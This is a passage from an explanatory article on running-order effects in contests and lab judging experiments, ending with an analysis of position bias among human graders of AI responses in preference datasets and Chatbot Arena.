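Kim, Park and Zhao found that the newcomer won about half the time in every round. Without an order effect, the newcomer should win half the time only in the opening round, and one time in seven by the sixth. The table compares a seven-singer contest without an order effect with one in which newcomers win half of all rounds.

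| Singer | Chance of winning her first duel, no order effect | Chance of winning the contest, no order effect | Chance of winning the contest if every round is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/2 |

The winning chance of one half doesn't hold in the longest contests, where the twelfth singer won 26% of the time, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is clearly below a half, but about three times an equal chance of one in twelve.

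A small change in the audience's approval could produce these results. Kim, Park and Zhao modelled an audience of 500 and singers of equal quality. For every round to be even, the share of "yes" votes had to rise only from 50% for the opening singer to 51.4% a few singers later. They report that their model's predicted votes were similar to the real ones. When competitors are this closely matched, a few votes can change who wins.

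The study also tested whether a reigning winner was harder to beat after a long run of victories, and found no significant difference. This doesn't help to identify the cause, because unbiased voters would produce the same result. The reigning winner has the highest vote so far, whether she got it one round ago or five.

The programme is still an imperfect model of pairwise comparison, because its audience says only whether it liked the singer it has just heard, never which of two singers is better. The late advantage is a rise in approval over the course of the show, which is not quite the same as a preference for the second item in a pair.

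### Contests that favour the first entrant

In the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, all the contestants bake the same dish from a pared-down recipe and put their dishes in randomly assigned places on a table. The judges taste the dishes in order along the table, without knowing who baked what, and rank them all from worst to best. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) watched 14 seasons of the show and found, in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, that the judges favoured the first dish.

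*Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025), an economics blog post, quotes the results. In an episode with ten dishes, going first improved a dish's rank by about one place. The first dish was also 14 to 15 percentage points more likely than later dishes to finish in the top half. Among the later dishes, position was not significantly related to rank, and the last dish had no advantage.

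The British seasons have about ten episodes each, so the data contain roughly 140 first dishes. With that many, the share in the top half would vary by about four percentage points through luck alone, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Stumm reports in *Sweetest of Studies* that Reimão got the idea for the study when she noticed that the first dessert seemed to do well on the show, and episodes that suggested a hypothesis are a poor test of it. The thirteen further seasons that the team collected from Australia, Canada, Kenya, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States are a better test, and the same pattern appeared there.

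One of Reimão's two student co-authors thought the last dish would score higher. The other wondered if it would score lower because the judges would be full or their taste buds tired. The team found no evidence for either effect.

The first entrant also had an advantage on a Japanese comedy programme, which Arai and Okazawa studied in a 2025 paper. Ten acts drew numbered balls from a box to decide their order. Immediately after each act, one hundred members of the public voted on whether it was worth broadcasting, and they could approve as many acts as they liked. The programme announced the results at the end and aired the top five.

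The first act's vote share was about 9.3% higher than that of acts in the middle of the order, and the last act's was about 3.1% higher. The chance of reaching the top five was about 20% higher for the first act and 5% higher for the last. The blog post gives the sample as 4,774 contests, but that must be the number of acts, since a weekly programme could not hold that many contests in fifteen years.

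### Why the pattern might differ

Kim and Park found almost no order effect in university entrance interviews in Seoul in 2018. Their data cover two admission tracks, with 4,081 and 4,022 applicants. The university randomly assigned the interview order within each group, and two interviewers graded every applicant independently. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and the few exceptions were too small to matter for admission.

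Kim and Park suggest that earlier studies may have found order effects because their data were less clean. This may be true of some contests, but it is hard to apply to the Japanese piano heats, which have a computerised draw and many more entrants than the interviews. A better explanation would have to account for contests that favour late entrants, early entrants or neither.

| Contest | How the order was set | Who judged, and when | Who did better |
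|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elisabeth finals | Lottery | Expert jury; individual marks private | Later players |
| Japanese piano heats | Computer draw | Five experts, after each player | Everyone after the first few |
| Figure skating, first round | Draw | 7 to 14 judges, after each skater | Later skaters |
| *Idol* | Not reliably random | Viewers, by phone vote | Later singers |
| *Immortal Songs 2* | Draw | Studio audience, after each singer | Later singers |
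| *Bake Off* technical challenge | Random places on a table | Expert judges, after tasting every dish | First dish |
| Japanese comedy programme | Lottery | 100 members of the public, after each act | First act, and the last slightly |
| Korean university interviews | Random assignment | Two interviewers, independently | Practically no difference |

The timing of the scores doesn't explain the reversal. *Bake Off* judges and Eurovision juries both decide at the end, yet later songs did better at Eurovision. Skating judges and the comedy audience both judge each performance immediately, and their order preferences also differ. Expertise doesn't explain it either, since both experts and members of the public have favoured earlier entrants in some contests and later ones in others. Tasting rather than watching isn't enough to explain it, because Asakawa and colleagues cite one drink-tasting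 study in which earlier samples did better and another in which later ones did.

The comedy programme and *Immortal Songs 2* both draw the order by lot and ask an amateur audience for a yes or no after each act. Yet the comedy audience favours the first act, while the *Immortal Songs 2* audience favours later ones. Their formats differ in that *Immortal Songs 2* announces a reigning winner after every round and only one singer succeeds, whereas the comedy programme withholds its results until the end and half of the comedians succeed.

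Arai and Okazawa stress the number of winners. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Is it advantageous to be first?* (2025), judges may be more likely to give the first act a default verdict, which helps when a contest has many winners. The same caution could hurt the first act when few can win. This fits the contrast between the comedy programme and *Immortal Songs 2*, but it fits the piano heats less well. They let through 35 to 45% of players, not much less than the comedy programme's 50%, and so small a difference seems unlikely to turn an advantage into a penalty.

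A default verdict doesn't easily explain the *Bake Off* result either. If judges give the first dish a middling verdict because they don't yet know the standard, it should finish near the middle of the ranking, but it finishes about a place higher than the others. The setting may matter more. The dishes follow the same recipe and stay on the table during tasting, so the judges don't have to compare the last dish with a distant memory of the first. If the advantage of appearing late depends on long sequences of dissimilar performances, it may not develop here.

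On this view, *Bake Off* may have the opening bonus seen at Eurovision without the later rise. The bonus that Haan and colleagues estimated would be worth about 1.1 places in a field of ten, close to the gain for the first dish. This similarity could be a coincidence, and not every contest has an opening bonus. The first pianists in the Japanese heats did worst, and New Wave's openers had no bonus.

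### Do later entrants simply perform better?

Even when a lottery sets the order, later performers may do better because they have watched their rivals, and the first performer may be more nervous. The Discover article *and the last shall be first*, about Bruine de Bruin's research, mentions that people might perform better when they follow others.

Playing conditions also change during the Queen Elisabeth Competition. Kim and Park note that the orchestra improves over the week and that previously unpublished pieces become more familiar. Either change could help finalists on the closing night. These changes seem less likely to explain why the second finalist does better than the first on the same evening, since the orchestra has had only one more performance to improve. But the second finalist could still benefit from the orchestra having warmed up, so the gap within an evening doesn't rule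 out playing conditions as a cause.

Asakawa and colleagues answer the objection about nerves by citing studies of written documents, in which order effects appeared even though the writers didn't know their place in the sequence. Those studies show that judges can cause an order effect on their own, but not that they caused the one in the piano heats. A pianist may still play worse because she knows she is first.

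This explanation can't apply to *Bake Off*, because the contestants finish baking before the tasting begins, so neither nerves nor the judges' reactions to earlier dishes can change the food. A dish could cool or melt while it waits, but that should make each later dish a little worse. In fact, the first dish does better and the rest show no clear trend. The first-dish advantage therefore probably comes from the judges.

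Comedians on the programme may have performed differently depending on when they appeared, but the most obvious differences would reduce the first act's advantage. If comedians improve after watching the others, or the first act suffers from nerves, the audience's preference for the first act is stronger than the vote shares suggest.

Applicants in the Korean interviews have little chance to learn from rivals, because they don't watch one another and have a fixed time to prepare after receiving the material. The near absence of an order effect fits the idea that later entrants in other contests do well because they have watched earlier ones. But the interviewers also discussed model answers in advance, which could have kept their standards steady. That explanation is less convincing for the separate interviews about applicants' school records, where order also made no practical difference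 even though there were no preset questions or model answers.

In the live contests where later entrants have an advantage, we can't tell whether they perform better or are judged more generously. *Bake Off* shows that judges can create an order effect by themselves, but one that favours the first entrant. Only studies using recordings or other unchanging items can show whether judges also create the late advantage.

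## Laboratory evidence on why order changes a judgment

When judges are given the same recordings, wines or shapes and only the order varies, any order effect comes from the judges. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations: judges remember some items better than others, give the newer item more weight when comparing items, avoid extreme scores until they know the range, or let one item affect the score of the next.

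### Memory

If judges give more credit to acts that are fresh in their memory, late acts should have their biggest advantage when judges score all the acts at the end. The advantage should shrink or disappear if judges score each act right after its performance.

The song contests don't fit this prediction. Later performers' advantage at Eurovision was similar under both procedures. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, treat this similarity as a reason to doubt that memory is the main cause. New Wave's judges score after every song, and later singers still do better.

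In *Order in Choice: Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people in Ontario two, three, four or five samples of wine each and asked them to name a favourite after tasting them all. Participants had about 25 seconds for each sample and ten seconds between samples. They expected different wines made from one grape variety, but each person's samples were all the same wine.

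The first wine was more popular than the second and third at every sequence length. Among the 32 people who tasted two samples, the published test statistic corresponds to 22 choosing the first and ten the second. If people favoured the wine freshest in their memory, more would have chosen the second. Memory could still play some part, since people also recall the first item on a list well, but the tasting lasted at most two and a half minutes.

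Mantonakis and colleagues also report that people who knew a lot about wine tended to favour the last sample when there were four or five. This finding is less secure because only 21 of these knowledgeable tasters had five samples. About 30% of them, or about six people, chose the last wine, when equal chances would give about four.

A more direct test would give people an unrelated task between the last item and the judgment. If late items do well because they are fresh in memory, that task should reduce their advantage. Canic and Pachur proposed this experiment in 2014, when nobody had yet run it.

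### Direction of comparison

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that someone who compares B with A concentrates on B, so the features that only B has count for more than the features that only A has. Features they share make no difference. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya explain that this theory can account for order effects of the kind Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003) tested, in which people judge a sequence of options one after another. A judge watching a new act compares it with an earlier one, so the new act's unique features count for more.

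Let $u_{\text{new}}$ and $u_{\text{old}}$ be the value of the features unique to each act. The new act's lead is then

$$D = w\,u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}, \qquad w > 1.$$

If $w$ is 1.25 and each singer has unique strengths worth four points, the later one leads by one point, but if each instead has unique faults worth minus four points, the later one trails by one. It would therefore count against the theory if late items still had an advantage when every item was unappealing, or if asking judges to compare the old item with the new one did not reverse the effect.

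There is good evidence that the direction of a comparison matters. *Asking comparative questions* reports four studies in which 118 students and 617 adults answered questions such as whether tennis is more or less exciting than soccer. Which item the question made the subject of the comparison substantially affected their answers. But these studies set the direction through the wording of a question, so they don't show that judges in a long contest always concentrate on the newest act.

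Mantonakis and colleagues suggest instead that people in the wine tasting keep a current favourite and test each new wine against it. Suppose the favourite wins each comparison 70% of the time. The first of five wines must then win four comparisons to be chosen, which has a probability of $0.7^4$, or 24%. The chances for the other four, in order, are 10%, 15%, 21% and 30%, so the first and last wines both do better than the ones in the middle. The researchers get an almost perfect fit by also assuming that later favourites are harder to beat, but they chose these numbers after seeing the data, so the fit is weak evidence for the model.

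Canic and Pachur turned the idea into a formula. A new option of quality $Q_{\text{new}}$ replaces a favourite of quality $Q_{\text{old}}$ with probability

$$p(\text{new}) = (1-\pi)\,\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{new}}+Q_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the judge sticks with the favourite without comparing quality at all. They ran 100,000 simulated sequences for each of 96 combinations of settings. Without this inertia, the first option never had an advantage. With longer sequences, the last option gained relative to equal chances and the first option lost. Differences in quality made the last option's advantage smaller, because a very good option had often appeared already.

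The same process can therefore favour the first of two wines and the last of twenty songs. Consistent with this, *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* reports a preference for the last option in a long tasting sequence. The model is hard to test, though, because a researcher can explain almost any mixture of early and late advantages by choosing the level of inertia after seeing the results.

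### Calibration

A professor who gives the first student of the day an A has no higher grade for a better student who comes later. If she fails the first student, she must also fail everyone who does equally badly, or be inconsistent. Giving a B, C or D leaves her more room to grade later students higher or lower. Unkelbach, Ostheimer, Fasold and Memmert (2012) argue that judges avoid extreme scores until they have worked out how to use the scale, a process they call calibration. Good performances then score lower when they come early, and bad ones score higher.

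They tested this with videos of real oral examinations, using 85 students and 16 professors as judges. Each judge graded six exams, with a clearly good or clearly poor one in first or fifth position. Unkelbach and Memmert report that good exams got significantly better grades when graded fifth than when graded first, and poor exams got significantly worse ones. Good exams never received an A when graded first, but received one 11.5% of the time when graded fifth. Poor exams received an F 22.4% of the time when graded first and 30.6% when graded fifth. With 101 judges split between conditions, the difference in failing grades could easily be chance, so the evidence for an effect on poor exams is the difference in average grades.

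These experiments show that judging alone can give a good performance an advantage for appearing late, which the live contests could not settle. They don't establish why. A good exam graded fifth, for example, may look better because it follows a poor one. Zorn and Unkelbach (2023), in *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?*, treat this kind of contrast as a competing explanation.

In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012), Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach had judges rate a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Twenty-one judges expected no further performances, and twelve of them chose "bad" or "good". Twenty expected to rate eight performances in total, and five of them chose "bad" or "good". Comparison with earlier gymnasts or memory of them can't explain the difference, because there were no earlier gymnasts. This is the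 best evidence that anticipation matters, but the sample is very small, and an exact test on those counts gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.06.

An experiment with German football referees supports the same conclusion. Bundesliga referees show fewer yellow cards in the first fifteen minutes than later, but players may commit fewer serious fouls early in a match. Unkelbach and Memmert therefore showed referees ten fouls, selected so that about half would justify a card. Referees who saw them in order, as scenes from one match, gave a card 36.4% of the time. Those who judged each scene separately, in random order, gave one 47.3% of the time.

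The theory predicts that calibration effects should be absent when performance has an objective measure, such as running time, and stronger in longer series. The Japanese piano heats don't fit the second prediction, because the first player's penalty was more than twice as large in heats with nine or fewer players as in larger ones. Judges may, however, treat a whole day of heats as one series.

Judging at the end of the sequence should also help, because judges then know the range before they score anything. In a fourth experiment from 2012, which Unkelbach and Memmert call preliminary evidence, judging at the end eliminated the calibration effect. If memory caused the order effect, this would have made it worse. But late songs also did well at Eurovision when juries scored at the end, so calibration probably doesn't fully explain those results.

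### The influence of the preceding item

A score can also depend on the item just before it. Judges may score an item closer to the previous one, which is called assimilation, or further from it, which is called contrast. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* found both at once when people rated faces. A face's rating was 0.21 points higher for each point the previous *rating* was above average. The attractiveness of the previous *face* had the opposite effect. Accuracy feedback after each face weakened the pull towards the previous rating.

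Contrast can affect real choices. Bhargava (2012), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that speed daters were less likely to want to see someone again if they had just met a more attractive person. Only recently met dates had this effect, and nearly all of it came from men's decisions.

Similarity may determine whether a score moves toward or away from the one before it. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes a gymnastics study in which judges gave successive gymnasts similar scores when they believed both came from the same country, but exaggerated the difference between them when they believed the countries were different.

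Scoring items one at a time can itself create an order effect, because rating one item can change the rating of the next. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes experiments in which everyone saw two made-up advertisements, one appealing and one unappealing, and rated the second. Some people also rated the first, and they gave the second a more extreme rating than those who had only seen the first.

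None of this can make late slots better on average when a lottery sets the order. Suppose each score is

$$y_k = q_k + \lambda\,(y_{k-1}-\mu),$$

where $q_k$ is the item's quality, $\mu$ is the average score and $\lambda$ is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Strong and weak predecessors are equally likely in every slot, so the second term averages zero. The influence matters to a singer who follows a star, but over many contests it doesn't favour the twentieth slot over the second. Researchers can test this explanation by moving two neighbouring items together to another part of the sequence. If only the predecessor matters, the second item's score should stay the same.

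Assimilation could spread a penalty from the opening slot to the next few. With $\lambda = 0.21$, a first-slot penalty of 0.117 standard deviations would lower scores by 0.025 in the second slot and 0.005 in the third. The penalty in the piano heats lasted longer than that, so assimilation of this strength would not explain it either.

### Judging circles one at a time

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, used a much simpler task to study how judges learn a scale. Paid online workers saw five or ten circles, one at a time, and judged the size of each relative to the whole set, using ten bins that ran from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%. They knew how many circles to expect but not their sizes. Accurate answers earned a bonus, and workers couldn't change earlier answers. The sizes were easy to tell apart side by side, so most errors came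 from memory or from the use of the scale.

In the first experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The scores fit the calibration pattern. The average scores of the different circles were closest together in first position, and in later positions the two smallest circles scored lower while the largest scored somewhat higher. Larger circles got higher scores even in first position, so the workers already had some basis for judging size. They had seen shapes in the instructions and could guess that no circle would be bigger than the screen.

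A second experiment, with 50 workers, showed how much ratings depend on what people have already seen. Everyone finished with the same five large circles. Workers who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 on a scale from 1 to 10. Workers who had already seen the same large circles gave them 6.78, down from 7.94 the first time. So whether a large circle gains by appearing late depends on whether the earlier circles make it look large for the set.

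The third experiment helps separate memory from calibration. Fifty workers saw circles with size ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 1 is the smallest, so the last circle was larger than the first but came after three bigger ones. When asked at the end, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last was larger than the first. Sixteen of them had still scored the two the wrong way round, so poor memory can't be the only reason for the error. Of the 25 who remembered wrongly, 24 had also scored the circles the wrong way round. Their memory may have caused the mistake, or they may have based their answer to the memory question on the scores they had just given.

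To model this behaviour, Wang and Pananjady assume that the $t$-th item gets the score

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $r_t$ is its rank among the first $t$ items, counting from the worst, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The first item always gets about 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. In the third experiment, the first circle should get 1/2 and the last 2/6, which is the mistake that most workers made.

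These scores are a sensible response to limited information. If every order is equally likely, $r/(t+1)$ is the judge's best estimate, by squared error, of where an item will finish in the full ranking. A careful, unprejudiced judge can therefore still produce an order effect because they have to score items before seeing them all.

In a random order, $r_t$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $t$, so the formula gives an average score of 1/2 in every position. A judge who scores this way uses a wider range of scores as the series continues but does not become more generous. In a contest, late slots should therefore produce more winners and also more last places.

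### Correcting the scores

If the formula is right, a researcher can recover the ranking from the scores. For each item, the correction finds the rank $r$ whose predicted score $r/(t+1)$ is closest to the judge's score, then inserts the item at that rank among the earlier ones.

Suppose four singers perform in this order: best, worst, second worst, second best. Without noise, their scores are 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60. The raw scores rank singer 4 first, with singers 1 and 3 tied for second. The correction starts with singer 1 alone and puts singer 2 below her. Singer 3's score of 0.50 is 2/4, so she goes second from the bottom, between the other two. Singer 4's score of 0.60 is 3/5, so she goes third from the bottom. The corrected order, from worst to best, is 2, 3, 4, 1, which matches the singers' true order.

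The correction always recovers the true ranking when there is no noise. In simulations with noise, it also did better than the raw scores, especially for items near the start. But Wang and Pananjady generated the simulated scores from their own formula, so the simulations mainly show that the method works when its assumptions are true.

The correction had mixed results with real workers. In the first experiment, where every order appeared equally often, the raw scores generally gave good rankings and the correction made them worse. In the other two, the correction could improve on the raw scores, but those experiments used orders chosen to produce large distortions. A contest that draws its running order at random is more like the first experiment.

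The over-correction happens partly because real judges already know something about the scale. Wang and Pananjady represent this knowledge as $n_0$ imaginary items that the judge saw beforehand, and replace $t+1$ in the formula with $n_0+t+1$. A larger $n_0$ means a more experienced judge and a smaller correction. In the second experiment, the method did badly with $n_0=0$ but did better than the raw scores with $n_0=5$ or $10$. An organiser would have to estimate $n_0$ without knowing the true ranking, a problem the researchers leave for future work. They recommend using the corrected ranking to supplement the scores, not replace them, for example to identify job candidates who deserve another look.

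*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model with fewer assumptions than earlier work about how judges change. The model lets a judge's severity and consistency vary over the scoring sequence, and it lets the agreement between two judges depend on when each saw an item.

### Where comparison and calibration disagree

Suppose a strong singer in a song contest deserves 8 out of 10 and a weak one deserves 4. Both are professionals, and each has some appealing features that nobody else has. Suppose these features are worth four points for the strong singer and two for the weak one, and that comparison gives them 25% more weight in the last slot. Suppose also that calibration leads judges to move the first score a quarter of the way towards a middling 6, and that they score accurately by the end.

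| Explanation | Singer | Score if first | Score if last | Gain from singing last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of comparison | Strong | 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
| Direction of comparison | Weak | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Calibration | Strong | 7.5 | 8.0 | +0.5 |
| Calibration | Weak | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The theories make the same prediction for the strong singer but different predictions for the weak one. Under comparison, the weak singer does better by singing last because her distinctive features are appealing, even if they aren't as good as her rivals'. Under calibration, she does better by singing first, when judges still hesitate to give low marks.

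The two theories make the same prediction if the weak singer is memorable mainly for her faults. If her unique features are worth minus two points, the extra weight lowers her score from 4.0 to 3.5, so singing last hurts her under both theories. A poor oral exam probably also stands out for its mistakes, so the students' and professors' grades fit both theories. A better test would use recordings of performers who are all good and check whether the least good of them gain or lose by appearing late.

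### Which explanation fits the contests?

The direction-of-comparison theory fits the song contests best. Most acts in an international final have attractive features, so the theory predicts that later acts will do better overall. Judges can also compare acts while they watch, which would explain why the effect appears whether they score immediately or at the end.

The theory explains a steady rise only if judges start from the previous act's score and add the new act's lead over that act, so that these leads add up. If judges compared every act with the same fixed standard, each act after the first would get a similar bonus, and the twentieth would do no better than the second. The adding-up assumption fits New Wave, where scores still rose after researchers left out the opening singers, better than the piano heats, where scores rose only over the first few slots.

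Calibration can also favour late acts on average if nearly all the acts deserve marks above the middle of the scale. Otherwise it should leave the average mark the same across slots but make both the winner and the last-placed act more likely to come from a later slot. The national finals that Haan and colleagues studied show a slight hint of this. The juries' slope was close to zero, which would put the winners' average position in the running order at about 0.53 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the actual average was 0.609. With 44 winners, the standard error is nearly 0.05, so the difference could be chance. A useful test would be to check whether the last-placed singers also tended to perform late.

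None of the four explanations easily accounts for the first dish's advantage on *Bake Off*. The judges know the range before they rank anything, and they hardly need to rely on memory. The bakers are good, so comparison should help the later dishes, and random placement cancels out the influence of the preceding dish. A tendency to stick with an early favourite would help the first dish, but that only describes the result unless researchers can say when judges will and won't have this tendency.

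Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found a similar preference in very quick choices. People tended to choose the first of two consumer items, and being shown first also helped criminals. Comparison and calibration can both explain why going first helps an unappealing option, but not why it would also help an appealing one. Carney and Banaji suggest that the preference may depend on how automatic the judgment is, so it may not apply to the *Bake Off* judges, who have time to taste ten dishes and rank them.

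## Order effects in people who grade AI outputs

If people comparing pairs of AI responses ignore position, and good responses are equally likely to appear in either position, each position should win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. Two Nvidia datasets come close to an even split overall, but parts of them differ from it by more than chance can explain.

### Which slot wins in Nvidia's data

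In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published human preferences for about 9,100 pairs of responses. Developers use such preferences to train reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. Each grader read a prompt and two responses, rated both on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, and then chose from a range of statements running from "Response 1 is much better" (scored −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (scored 3). Graders could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't rate them as equally good.

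Three to five people graded most pairs. The researchers averaged the three verdicts that were closest together and rounded the result, so a pair could be tied even if its graders disagreed. They dropped about a tenth of the tasks because even the three closest verdicts were too far apart.

Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. This gap of 5.1 percentage points is more than five standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding ties, Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks.

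Most of the gap comes from close calls. Graders rated Response 2 slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. A position bias should be most visible in close calls, because graders had to pick a response even when they saw little difference. Wang and colleagues mention that graders may have been more impressed by the response they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the responses in the second slot, in which case the gap could reflect a difference in quality.

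The helpfulness ratings show a similar gap. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This doesn't show whether the responses in the second slot were better or the graders were biased towards that slot. The same graders gave these ratings with both responses available to them, so either would raise both measures.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same preference scale for 40,476 tasks, with responses from 17 language models. There were more than 6,400 graders, including people with software engineering experience for the code tasks and people with relevant degrees for the science and technology (STEM) tasks. The overall mean preference was almost zero (−0.003), but the means differed between subsets. A negative mean in the table shows that graders preferred Response 1 on average, and the last two columns are calculated from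 the published figures.

| Subset | Tasks | Mean preference | Standard deviation | Mean in standard errors | Mean in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.042 | 2.0 | 0.015 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.023 | 2.056 | 0.8 | 0.011 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 1.923 | −6.3 | −0.067 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 1.700 | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 1.950 | −0.3 | −0.002 |

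The overall mean is close to zero because a lean towards Response 1 in the code tasks cancels a weaker lean towards Response 2 in the rest. For code, the standard error is

$$\frac{1.923}{\sqrt{8857}} \approx 0.020,$$

which puts the mean about six standard errors from zero. The lean is still small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It is the shift that would result if 6.4% of verdicts changed from "Response 2 is slightly better" to "Response 1 is slightly better".

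Wang and colleagues consider this a low position bias and again suggest that either the graders or an uneven placement of models could have caused it. If a coin toss had decided which response came first, uneven placement would be hard to accept as the explanation for a difference of six standard errors, because the standard error already accounts for chance variation in placement. So either graders favoured the first response, or something other than chance influenced which models' responses went first.

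A fairly modest imbalance in which model appears first could look like an order effect. Suppose the stronger model in a code pair leads by 0.8 points on average. If it appeared first in 58% of the tasks, unbiased graders would produce a mean of −0.128. Confirming that placement was random would rule out this explanation, as would a swap test, because each response would then appear in both positions.

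Researchers who know which model wrote each response can also estimate the bias without reversing individual pairs. Suppose the mean is −0.6 when model X comes first and model Y second, and 0.4 when the order is reversed. Half the sum of these means, −0.1, is the bias towards the first slot. Half the difference, 0.5, is X's lead over Y. The calculation requires a similar mix of prompts in both orders.

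It is not obvious why graders would favour the first response for code but not for other tasks. Scale AI managed the code, general and STEM graders, so a change of contractor can't be the reason. Code responses were the longest, averaging about 2,100 characters, and a grader who had already found a working solution might have read the second response less carefully. That is only a guess, and uneven placement could explain the difference just as well.

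### Reversing the pairs

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test with people in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They hired 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them into 25 groups of three, with each group judging answers to a single question. Each worker saw 15 pairs of answers in one order and the same 15 in reverse, for a total of 2,250 verdicts. Workers double-clicked a button to open answer A and then opened answer B, so the task was partly sequential even though it compared two texts.

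Koo and colleagues counted how often a worker chose the answer shown first in both orders, and how often a worker chose the one shown second in both orders. For people, they report only the larger share, 20%. A worker who tossed a coin every time would average 25% for each. The workers were therefore somewhat more consistent than coin tosses, but the 20% doesn't show whether they had a position bias.

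The missing share could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. If it was zero, swap inconsistency would be 20%, and every verdict that changed with the order would have favoured the same slot, which would be a clear position bias. If it was 20%, swap inconsistency would be 40%, but the changed verdicts would have favoured each slot equally often, which would mean the workers were just inconsistent.

Workers with no position bias could easily produce the reported figure. Suppose a worker picks the answer they generally prefer with probability $p$ each time, whatever its slot. To choose the first answer in both orders, the worker must pick the preferred answer once and the other answer once, which happens with probability

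$$p(1-p).$$

This equals 20% when $p$ is about 0.72. A worker who sticks to their own preference 72% of the time would therefore choose the first answer twice in 20% of pairs and the second answer twice in another 20%.

The number of verdicts also makes the experiment look more precise than it is. The three workers in each group judged the same pairs, and all the answers they saw were to one question, so the experiment is closer to 25 small studies than to 2,250 separate observations. In another part of the project, six workers ranked 13 answers to each question, but that task had no reversed pairs, so it adds no evidence about position.

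Memory is another problem, because the workers saw every pair twice within a set of 30, and many individual answers more often. A worker who recognised a pair might repeat the earlier choice to be consistent, which would hide a position bias. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how to rank machine translations, tested language models for position bias but did not run a detailed test on people because of this problem. It says such a test would be valuable if someone could solve it.

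To avoid showing anyone the same pair twice, researchers can show half the graders a pair in one order and the other half the same pair reversed. The difference between the groups estimates the average position bias, although it can't show whether any particular person would have chosen differently in the other order.

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that showed people the same pairs of AI responses in both orders, but researchers have balanced the speaking order in a related task, judging debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (n = 369), so they chose the first speaker in roughly 61% of debates.

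By contrast, *PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence in language models, can't show whether its human graders had a position bias. The graders chose between two people trying to persuade someone, and the correct answer was the second option in most of the examples they saw, so a grader who often chose the second option may just have been answering correctly.

### A count that the Arena data could provide

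Chatbot Arena's votes could also show whether people prefer the response on the left or the right. The same brief search found no published count, but the site's operators have released the votes, so anyone can count them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanies a release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, and each row records whether model A won, model B won, the vote was a tie or both responses were bad.

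*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 1.26 million votes from an older, much larger public log. About 800,000 of them chose one response over the other. The standard error on the share of those votes going to the left-hand response would be about 0.06 percentage points, so even a lean of a quarter of a point would be detectable. If the site assigns the sides at random, such a lean would have to come from the voters. Counting these votes would give a much more precise estimate than the reversed-pair experiment, and nobody would have to judge the same pair twice.

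### Later votes in the same session

Order can also matter from one pair to the next. Since a redesign in May 2025, Arena visitors have been able to ask a follow-up question after they vote, and the site then draws two new models to answer it. LMArena calls a vote's position in such a conversation its "evaluation order". About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation, and the longest conversation in the data has 118 votes.

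Evaluation order affects the leaderboard. When LMArena added later votes to the first ones, every Gemini model's score fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. One possible explanation is that people judge differently as a session goes on.

The models' task changes during a session too. After a vote, the site passes the winning response to both new models as part of the conversation. If the vote was a tie or "both are bad", each new model receives the previous response from its own side. A later model therefore continues a conversation that another model has shaped. LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first and second vote when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, and the decline was even smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

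People who continue a conversation may also ask different questions from people who leave after one vote. The change in scores therefore shows that evaluation order affects the leaderboard, but it doesn't show that voters change their standards within a session.

### Voters who become harder to please

Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to test whether people judged the same models more harshly as the months passed. They excluded any model that its developer might have updated without changing its name. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs, and the researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times.

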